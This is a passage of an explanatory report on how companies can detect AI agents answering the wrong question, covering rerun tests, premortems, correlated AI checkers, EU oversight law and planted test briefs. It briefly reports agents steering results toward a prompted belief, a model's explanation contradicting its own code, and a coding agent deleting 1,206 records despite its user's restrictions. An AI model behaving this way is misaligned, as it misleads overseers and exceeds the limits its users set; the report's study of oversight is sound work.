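Before reading the results, someone should complete the sentence "We would have decided differently if the analysis had found that..." and check whether the analysis could have found it. Anyone who sets a threshold after seeing the results can easily choose one that supports the decision they prefer.

In the subscription case, the sentence might end "...most customers leave for reasons other than the price." The test exposes the framing failure because the discount report, which covers only price-sensitive customers, could not have shown this.

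A good analysis may well leave the decision unchanged. It is still useful if it could have changed the decision, just as a bridge inspection that finds no fault is worth paying for because it could have found one.

Intelligence agencies face the same problem when they judge their reports. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle describes three methods they have used, all of which he finds imperfect: checking whether the analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker. The discount report would do well on the first two checks, and the test applies a version of the third before anyone acts.

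Michael Schrage of MIT has proposed something similar for AI agents, called "Reflective Escrow", according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. A company would hold a proposed decision and the reasoning behind it for review before acting. The proposal is theoretical, with no evidence yet that the procedure works.

An analysis that could have changed the decision may still rely on a measure or method the decision owner would have rejected. Checking whether that matters requires more calculation.

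### Rerun the analysis with other framing choices

Competent analysts can get very different results from the same data. In *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the spread. A reviewer who judges one report to be sound therefore still knows little about whether another sound report would reach the same result.

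Agents show the same spread. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, including the one about referees. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, so the analysts had less freedom than an ordinary brief would give them. A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected about a third of the runs. Among the runs it accepted, the analysts still often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. On a US election survey, they even disagreed about the direction of the effect. The models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and some of the spread came from instructions to be sceptical or to look for confirmation.

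Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how an agent's starting belief affects its analysis. They told some agents that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and others that it strengthens that support, then told all of them to analyse the same survey rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two groups' results were almost the same after the first round but diverged in later rounds, and the agents then tended to report a model that suited their belief. The groups disagreed even when the researchers had shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes.

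Reading the reports would not have exposed this. Across four such questions, 137 of 160 reports passed a review by another AI system. In a sample of 40 reports, a majority of human experts found no major error in 31.

The two studies differ on how much a belief matters. In Bertran and colleagues' tests, describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly, while telling agents to seek confirmation changed them a lot. A manager who writes "we believe most customers leave over the price" is giving the agent a belief to test, not asking it to adopt that belief. Still, the stated belief is a reason to check any of the agent's choices that favour the manager's view.

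To run the test, someone lists the framing choices in the report and a defensible alternative to each. The agent then repeats the analysis with every combination of options, and the reviewer counts how often the decision changes.

This example uses the farming cooperative from the trial, with invented results. The board will extend the advisory service to every farm if it raises productivity by at least 3.5%. The reported gain is 2.0%, so the service misses the threshold. That estimate depends on four choices, and the other option for each would have given a higher estimate.

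| Choice | Percentage points the other option adds | Combinations that pass with the other option | Combinations that pass with the original option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 1.5 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Method of comparison | 1.0 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Weighting of farms | 0.8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Farms covered | 0.4 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Four choices with two options each give 16 combinations, and ten of them reach 3.5%. These include all eight that use the other measure, which alone raises the estimate from 2.0% to 3.5%. The remaining two keep the original measure but change both the method of comparison and the weighting, which brings the estimate to 3.8%, or to 4.2% if the choice of farms changes as well.

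The board should therefore choose the measure of productivity, because it owns the decision. If it meant harvest per unit of cost, the service passes regardless of the agent's other choices. If it meant harvest per hectare, someone has to examine the comparison and the weighting closely. The choice of farms never changes the outcome, so the agent can make it. The reviewer should ask the board which measure it meant before revealing which one the service passes. Otherwise, the board may pick the measure that gives the answer it wants.

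Changing one choice at a time takes four reruns, while testing every combination takes 15. In this example, changing one at a time would correctly show that the measure matters, but it would also suggest that the comparison and the weighting don't, because neither changes the answer by itself.

The ten passes don't mean the service has a 62.5% chance of being good enough. Some combinations may be much more sensible than others, and adding a fifth choice to the list would change the count without changing anything on the farms.

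Reruns are cheap. An analysis by one of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 15 reruns would cost about $25 and take less than four hours one after another. But the number of combinations doubles with each two-way choice, so testing every combination of ten choices would take 1,024 runs and cost about $1,700, unless the agent writes a single program that runs through them all.

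Giving the agent the same brief again is a weaker test. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that researchers can replay how an agent chose an analysis, which they can't do with a person. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results varied even between runs with identical settings, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. The study covered one task, and the models wrote their code in a single attempt. Even if ten replays agree, they may only reflect a strong default like the one in the cooperative trial, so the reviewer has to specify the other options.

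Miao and colleagues use large numbers of varied runs to estimate what they call the m-value, the probability that an analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They used agents to map the possible analyses of the immigration survey and compared them with what human research teams had published. About 5% of the teams' reports would have fallen among the most extreme 5% if they had been a random draw from those analyses, but 13.5% did. A manager who receives a surprising forecast could have agents run the analysis in many ways to see how often the result is at least as extreme.

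The rerun test only covers choices that someone has listed. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) warns that a fixed list can leave out small decisions that change the conclusion. The test also leaves most of the original question unchanged. The subscription company could rerun its analysis with a different period, measure and set of customer groups, and every version would still recommend a discount.

### Have someone else frame the problem

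To find an option that the analysis left out, the company needs someone who hasn't seen the question. The reviewer gives a colleague or a different model a short description of the situation, including the decision, the budget and the available data, but not the question, the favoured option or the report. The recipient writes down which question they would answer, how they would measure success and what they would look at first.

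For the subscription company, the description could be:

> The company loses 10,000 subscribers a month and has $200,000 this year to reduce that number. It has payment records, customer records and an exit survey. What should it find out before it spends the money?

Most people would probably start by asking why the subscribers leave, and someone who sorts the losses by cause will find the failed payments. The goal needs careful wording, though. "The company wants to stop customers cancelling" would reveal part of the earlier framing, because customers whose cards failed didn't cancel anything.

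If the new question differs from the old one, the reviewer has to find out why. The manager may have a good reason for the narrower question, or the colleague may be wrong. The colleague may also share an assumption common throughout the company, so agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) offers the closest evidence on whether a model can do the colleague's job. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In each case the obvious approach predicts the wrong thing, because earlier decisions affected the recorded outcomes.

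In an invented example, a child protection agency has records of 100 similar families. It investigated and helped 80 of them, and 5% of those children later came to harm. It did nothing for the other 20, and 30% of those children came to harm. The average in the records is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. A staff member deciding whether to ignore a call needs to know the risk without help, which is 30% if the two groups are otherwise alike. A program trained on all the records would predict 10%, making the families who benefit most from help look safe to ignore. Training it only on families who received no help would solve the problem.

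Without a hint, the five newest models wrote a suitable program in 2% of healthcare responses, 23% of child welfare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the request described the intervention and how staff would use the predictions, the models wrote a suitable program almost every time. Describing the situation can therefore help a model a great deal, even without mentioning the correct method.

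The description also included how past decisions affect outcomes, which is most of the information the models needed. Whoever writes the description for the fresh-framing test may not know the equivalent fact, but at the subscription company they could at least mention that payment records exist.

The reviewer should read the model's explanation as well as its proposed question. In 57% of the newest models' child welfare responses without a hint, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the program ignored it. In one response, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its predictions described risk under past screening practices, not risk without services. A manager who runs the program without reading that sentence would mistake the first kind of risk for the second.

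### What structured techniques add

A team with several possible explanations for its losses may want a formal way to choose between them. Intelligence agencies have long used structured techniques for this, and a US law made them mandatory after the intelligence failures that preceded the September 2001 attacks and the invasion of Iraq. One of the best known, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, uses a table with explanations in the columns and evidence in the rows. The analyst scores each piece of evidence from −2 to 2 on how well it fits each explanation, then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

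The method ignores evidence in favour of an explanation. If five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one explanation and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another, the second ranks higher because its negative scores total −1 rather than −2.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. A randomly chosen half learned it and used it to judge which of four tribes a detained person belonged to. They were better than the other half at telling which clues were useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

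*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the table by itself on 161 university staff and students. The table did not make participants less likely to rely only on supporting evidence, but a version with the rows and columns swapped did. The paper also describes a trial with 191 law students in which the full technique made no difference to how they sought evidence or judged a suspect's guilt.

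*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) reports a more encouraging result. In a small sample of intelligence reports, the minority that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. A company testing its question wants the same breadth, but analysts may have used the techniques on subjects that were broader to begin with, and the review reached no definite conclusion.

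Arithmetic did help the British analysts. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across people, and the average error fell by 61%. A company can do the same with forecasts that several people have made separately. It can't average questions, but it can ask people to write theirs down before discussing them.

### Imagine that the decision has failed

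In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Collins's *The premortem* sets out the procedure as the psychologist Gary Klein described it in 2007. The leader explains the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including any they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who then uses the list to improve the plan. MITRE's *Premortem* calls for at least six people, 20 minutes of preparation and a one-hour session.

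The subscription company's version might begin, "It's December. We have spent the $200,000 on discounts and we're still losing 9,000 customers a month. What happened?" Someone from billing might reply that a discount won't keep a customer whose card has expired, an answer that is less likely to come up if only the marketing team is in the room.

The method works best when someone already knows about the problem and hasn't mentioned it. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. A member who had been silent until then said the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. In another team's 90-minute opening meeting, no one had mentioned a company review that was due before the team could prepare its case.

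In a 1989 experiment, participants who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Collins points out that the experiment didn't find that imagining failure makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome, although people often cite it as proof of this.

Later experiments did assess quality. In one that Collins describes, 101 programme managers and engineers worked in teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert reviewers judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams also found more of the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project the exercise was based on.

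*Improving Planning*, a thesis on the premortem, had mixed results. Teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem instead of the standard military review. In a second experiment, people who did a premortem came up with no more reasons or solutions than people who imagined the worst case. In a third, people who did a premortem gave more reasons.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the least favourable evidence, from four experiments in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. Imagining failure made participants less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but no more likely to act to improve their results. They also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck.

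Those participants worked alone on personal tasks, so a team with a budget may behave differently. Still, a company shouldn't count a loss of confidence as a success. A premortem at the subscription company could produce a long list of reasons for failure involving competitors and the economy without changing the plan. The leader can ask for at least one reason that the team could check in its own data, and have someone check it before the decision. None of these experiments tested whether a premortem exposes a wrong question rather than a weak plan.

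### AI checkers and shared blind spots

A company could also have a second AI system, or several, review the first one's work. How much this helps depends on whether the systems miss the same failures. Suppose two systems each catch 50 of 100 framing failures. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will catch about 25 of the 50 that the first missed, for a total of about 75. If both miss the same 50, the total stays at 50.

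Real checkers' errors partly overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better and compared the models' mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

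If two checks that each catch half of all framing failures had that correlation, the chance that both miss a given one would be:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.39

Together they would catch 61%, well short of 75%. This estimate uses a correlation from a different task, and nobody has measured that correlation for framing failures.

Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into a number of independent judges:

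independent judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

For the three models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families counted as about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully beat the best single model.

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that, among the newer and stronger models they tested, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small models were wrong more often. On one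 dataset, a majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On another dataset, the larger group did better.

Voting also discards useful objections. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody can tell from the votes which one. A reviewer with several AI checkers should therefore investigate an objection even if only one raises it, and accept that some objections will be false alarms.

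A test with supplier invoices found no benefit from an AI supervisor. *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, Teo's article for the World Economic Forum, describes a system of agents that investigates and resolves invoice errors. Teo and a co-author at MIT compared a simple version, in which agents work in a fixed order, with one in which a supervising agent checks each output and can send it back. The supervised version was slower, used more computation and was no more accurate. Both versions resolved the same invoices.

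The test used only 44 invoices, and even the worst configuration in the comparison of models resolved 91% of them without human help, so the supervisor probably had few mistakes to correct. Teo also cautions that these invoices contained clearly defined errors, and that the chance to try again may be decisive on the ambiguous cases that people find hardest. Framing failures are more like those ambiguous cases. The test therefore gives a reason not to use a supervisor on routine invoices, but it doesn't show whether one would help with an analysis of lost customers.

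The information a checker receives may matter more than who made the checker. At the subscription company, a second model that receives the same brief, the same exit survey and the finished report is likely to agree with the first. If the same model had the payment records and not the report, it could count the failed payments.

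## Assigning responsibility and measuring how often wrong questions are caught

People tend to skip tests like these unless running them is part of someone's job. Even then, the company won't know how many wrong questions the tests miss. Governments and banks have long acted on analyses that their decision-makers didn't carry out, so their rules on who is responsible are a reasonable place to start.

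### Who should own the frame

The decision owner should be responsible for the frame. She should approve the question, the measure of success, the scope and the options before the agent's main work begins, as well as any later change, because she knows what she has to decide and will have to explain the result. She can't pass that duty to the software. In the humanities case, the court held officials responsible for the answers they had adopted from ChatGPT. But a decision owner can still choose the wrong frame, so someone else has to question her choice. The head of customer retention at the subscription company, for example, might have approved a comparison of discounts without hesitation.

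The British civil service divides the work similarly, into four roles defined in the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). The commissioner requests the analysis, agrees that the plan will meet the need and accepts the result. The analyst designs the work and carries it out. The assurer reviews it and adds checks where necessary. The approver examines the analyst's and assurer's work and confirms that the checks were adequate. A team can fill a role, but one person has to be accountable for it. The commissioner corresponds to the decision owner and the assurer to the reviewer.

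At the start, the analyst writes down the question, its context and the limits of the analysis, and the commissioner signs this specification. If the commissioner can't state the problem clearly, the two work it out together, for example by drawing the situation and the people involved. Later, verification checks the analysis against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. The discount report would pass verification but fail validation.

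In practice the difference can disappear, because the handbook also recommends using the specification as a reference for validation. If the specification asks for the best discount, a report on discounts meets it, even if discounts are the wrong question. The handbook recommends but does not require that the assurer confirm at the start that the commissioner and analyst have understood the problem. For an expensive decision, a company would do better to require this check.

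The 2025 edition added advice on AI, which it mostly treats as a "black box" model, one whose workings people can't easily see. It recommends that the commissioner and analyst discuss whether such a model suits the problem, and that subject experts check its output. The advice is about analysts who build or buy a model, not AI systems that do the analyst's job.

The analyst and the assurer must always be different people, even on small jobs where one person holds several other roles. A manager who briefs an agent and then checks its report seems to comply, since the agent did the analysis, but she is checking a question she wrote herself. A human analyst might have challenged that question in their first conversation, but an agent often won't. A company that uses agents should therefore have one person write the brief and another check the question.

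### A reviewer who can change something

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and supervisors have published guidance on the risks since 2011. The current US version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued jointly with two other agencies in April. The guidance warns that even a sound model with accurate output can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Such misapplication is close to a framing failure.

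The guidance recommends that developers begin with a clear statement of purpose. Before anyone uses the model, validators assess its "conceptual soundness", which includes the main modelling choices, assumptions and data selection. A validator at the subscription company would have had to ask why the data included only customers who cared about price.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get it changed. The acting chairman of the humanities agency had the expertise but not the influence, because the people who wrote the question could ignore him. The manager who reviews her own brief can easily get it changed, but she isn't independent enough to judge it objectively.

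A company can apply these ideas only by analogy. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because the technology is new and changing fast, and left banks to choose their own controls for it. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information about such systems. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't itself enforceable. It is based on supervisors' experience and industry feedback, so it can't be used to estimate what share of wrong questions an effective challenge would catch.

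### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will apply to some agents. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article mentions this danger particularly for systems that inform or recommend decisions, as a workflow agent's report does. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

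"High-risk" covers two groups of systems. The first is AI used for certain purposes in eight sensitive areas. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services among them. The second is AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as some medical devices and machinery. A comparison of discounts would normally belong to neither group. But the European Commission counts a system that runs background checks on job applicants as high-risk, so an agent that ranks applicants would probably be high-risk too.

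These duties don't apply yet. Those for the sensitive areas were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to technical standards and national supervision running late.

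Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, even though the bias occurs at the company using the system and depends partly on workload and training there. They think that company should share the duty, since it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (European Commission, *Article 26*). They also see a considerable risk that providers will just add a notice about the bias. The experts in Anthropic's trial knew they were working with an agent and mostly followed it anyway, which is some reason to doubt that a notice would help much.

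### Watching without knowing what to look for

Huang (2026) objects in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that oversight rules guarantee only that someone was watching, not that they were watching the right thing. Users approve individual steps, such as running a command, but the harm comes from their combined effect. A record might contain 47 approvals without showing what they led to. In one of Huang's examples, an investor wrote his main restrictions for a coding agent in capital letters. The agent worked well enough for eight days, then deleted 1,206 records on the ninth.

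Article 14 doesn't require anyone to ask whether a system answers a useful question. It does state that oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a law that covers both schools and power stations can't list every sign of trouble. But a recruiter could fully understand a ranking of applicants and be ready to override it without noticing that it answers the wrong question. For example, it might rank applicants by how long they are likely to stay, when the company needs people who can start on a difficult project next week.

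Huang favours tools that ask the user to approve the desired end state before work begins. Huang argues that if nobody can formally specify the outcome, the user has given the agent a licence rather than a task. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out most analyses in which framing matters. It also wouldn't have helped the subscription company, whose manager could easily have specified and approved a ranked list of discounts.

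A company can be more precise than the law about what its reviewers should look for. The job description might read, "Before checking any figures, decide whether this report could have changed the decision. If not, send it back." The company can then measure whether reviewers do this successfully.

### Planting wrong questions among real work

To measure the catch rate, a company can deliberately give its reviewers some reports that answer the wrong question, much as many companies send their staff fake phishing emails. The UK's energy department does something related in training sessions, where staff examine a "purposefully sabotaged model", according to the Government Analysis Function. Those staff know the model is faulty, but when a company measures ordinary work, the reviewers must not know which reports are planted.

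Laux and Ruschemeier explain why ordinary work rarely provides this evidence. A single decision can't prove that someone relied too much on a system, so an investigator needs many decisions and the right answer to each. Recreating the decisions afterwards would probably cost too much. Planted briefs provide both the decisions and the right answers from the start.

1. Appoint a coordinator who doesn't review reports and who keeps the only list of planted briefs.
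2. Choose decisions for which people who know the business agree on the right question, then write briefs that ask a different one. Vary the fault, for example by using too few options, the wrong measure or a mistaken belief about the cause. The company's own past failures, with the details changed, make the most realistic material.
3. Define a catch in advance. For the discount brief, "Why are these customers leaving?" would count, and "Can we see a longer period?" would not.
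4. Add some briefs that ask the right question, to count false alarms.
5. Tell all reviewers that some of their work will be planted, and that nobody will use the results to judge individuals.
6. Run the briefs through the agent and send the reports to reviewers in the usual way.
7. Stop every planted report as soon as the reviewer has finished with it, and tell the reviewer. Then label or delete the file, or an agent may find it in a shared folder next month and use it as a source.
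8. Count the catches, the misses and the false alarms.

If a planted brief concerns a decision the company still has to make, the coordinator also runs the correct brief so that the real work goes ahead. The decision owner then has to know about the test, so it measures the reviewer's checks but not her own.

Sometimes the agent itself objects to the brief. The coordinator should record these objections separately, because the reviewer then has no misframed report to catch. Suppose the company plants 50 wrong questions and the agent objects to 10. It writes reports on the other 40, and reviewers catch 26 of them.

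### What 26 catches out of 40 can prove

The measured catch rate is 26 out of 40 reports, or 65%. With so few reports, luck has a large effect on that figure. Wilson's method, a standard calculation for small counts, gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%. If the company repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

In the earlier cost example, delegation was worthwhile only if the review caught more than 65.5% of framing failures. The interval extends far below and far above that rate, so the test can't show that the company meets the requirement. The review would have had to catch at least 33 out of 40 for the whole interval to be above 65.5%.

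The same 26 catches are enough to decide other cases. When the alternative to the agent was an analyst who misframes 2% of tasks, the required catch rate was 42.5%, and the whole interval lies above that. The required rate rose to over 94% when a wrong decision would cost $2 million, and the review clearly falls short of it.

More planted briefs narrow the interval, but slowly:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / number of reports)

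At a catch rate of 65%, 40 reports give a margin of about 15 percentage points, and reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 350 reports. Distinguishing 65% from 65.5% would take about 35,000. No company will use that many, so companies should delegate only where the measured rate is well above the required rate.

A small team can still learn something from five planted briefs. Reviewers who catch half of all wrong questions would miss all five only about 3% of the time, so catching none is strong evidence that the review is weak.

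The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who objects to every report will catch every wrong question. Suppose the company also planted 20 sound briefs and the reviewers objected to 3 of them, or 15%. Among 1,000 real analyses, of which 5% have the wrong frame, they would object correctly to about 33 and wrongly to about 142. If each false alarm takes an hour to clear up at $80, the false alarms would cost roughly $11,400, far less than the 33 avoided losses of $200,000 each. The greater danger is that decision owners will start ignoring objections because four out of five are unfounded.

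The result may overstate how often reviewers catch wrong questions. People who know that some reports are planted probably look harder than usual, although they may continue to do so if the company keeps planting briefs. The people who write the briefs can only include faults they have thought of, and nobody at the subscription company had thought of failed payments.

Two reviewers can roughly estimate how many framing failures go unnoticed in real reports by checking the same reports independently. Suppose one finds 10 failures, the other finds 8, and 4 failures appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40%. If the second reviewer found 40% of all failures, the total is 8/0.4, or 20. Together the reviewers found 14, so they missed 6. This method usually underestimates the total, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious failures and miss the obscure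 ones.

### Records for a later diagnosis

When a decision goes badly, a company needs to know whether the analysis behind it addressed the wrong question and, if so, who or what introduced that question. The published instructions made it possible to trace this for the two government reviews, and a company can keep a record of the equivalent instructions for each important analysis.

| Record | What someone can find out from it later |
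|---|---|
| The original brief, with its author and date | Whether the question was already wrong when the agent received it |
| The agent's restated question | Whether the agent changed the question |
| Each framing choice, with the options, who proposed it and who approved it | Which choice led to the conclusion, and whether a person considered it |
| Objections and the replies to them | Whether someone noticed the fault and a manager overruled them |
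| The decision and its outcome | Whether the analysis helped |

The first two records point to different remedies. If the brief asked how to lose fewer customers and the agent restated this as a question about discounts, the company needs a better checkpoint. If the brief itself asked about discounts, it needs better briefs.

The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping a decisions log that records the reason for each decision, its date, who made it and who signed it off. When an agent is involved, the log should also record who proposed each decision, whether a person or the agent. Someone should fill it in when each decision is made, because the experts in Anthropic's trial seldom mentioned the agent afterwards.

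Banks compare a model's forecasts with what later happened, but this comparison can mislead when the analysis answered the wrong question. If the discount report forecast that 1,500 customers would stay and exactly 1,500 did, the forecast was perfect, but the company still loses 8,500 customers a month. The outcome record needs both the figure the report predicted and the figure the decision was supposed to change.

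Evidence of who reviewed the work has to be specific. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends recording a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It notes that teams preparing for the EU rules often point to an organisational chart instead. It also helps to record how long each review took. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check these times for signs of inattention, such as someone approving a long report within two minutes.

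Under the EU rules, companies that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That is too short to catch many framing failures. The subscription company measures success by who is still paying after six months, so it would be free to delete the logs just as the first results came in. Keeping the records until the outcome is known makes more sense.

### What the measures cost

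Suppose each planted brief takes two hours to write and agree on, at $80 an hour, and the agent and the review cost another $550, as in the earlier example. Seventy briefs, 50 with wrong questions and 20 sound ones, would cost about $50,000. For a company that delegates 400 analyses a year, that is about $124 per analysis. A company that delegates 40 would save only $18,000 a year at the $450 per task from the earlier example, so it should plant five briefs for about $3,550 and accept a rough estimate of how often wrong questions are caught.

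The reviews take much more time than the test, and Reid and colleagues list overloaded human oversight as a risk of systems with many agents. The Government Analysis Function advises matching the effort to the risk and complexity of the analysis, and telling the commissioner which risks remain if time runs out. For a company with too few reviewers, that means checking whether the analysis behind expensive decisions answers the right question and checking only the figures in routine reports, unless the company delegates less.

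Staff may also game the test. Reviewers could learn to recognise planted briefs by an unfamiliar department or a missing email thread, warn each other, or object to everything in the weeks when they expect a test. Using realistic material and including sound briefs makes this harder, but the incentives around the test probably matter more. Holmström argues that targets for the volume of work reward people for accepting an agent's output quickly, so a reviewer with a weekly quota loses by raising an objection. How managers respond to misses also affects whether people hide them. After the UK's education department made an error in its school funding figures for 2024–25, it published an independent review that praised the team for taking responsibility and learning openly. This is one encouraging case, though it involved a real mistake rather than a planted one.

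Delegating analysis to agents could gradually erode the expertise people need to oversee it. Holmström expects that as teams reorganise around agents, people early in the process will do less analysis of their own, and people later on will assume that someone has already checked. Their expertise then fades while they remain accountable. Holmström argues for this effect but does not measure it, and the opposite is possible, since people who no longer have to build spreadsheets could spend more time on the question.

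Repeated tests would reveal only a large decline in the catch rate. To reliably detect a fall from 65% to 50%, a company would need about 170 planted reports before and 170 after. It should give people practice without waiting for that evidence. After a test, reviewers can go through the planted briefs they missed. They can also take a few real problems each month and write down the question, the measure and the options before anyone briefs an agent.
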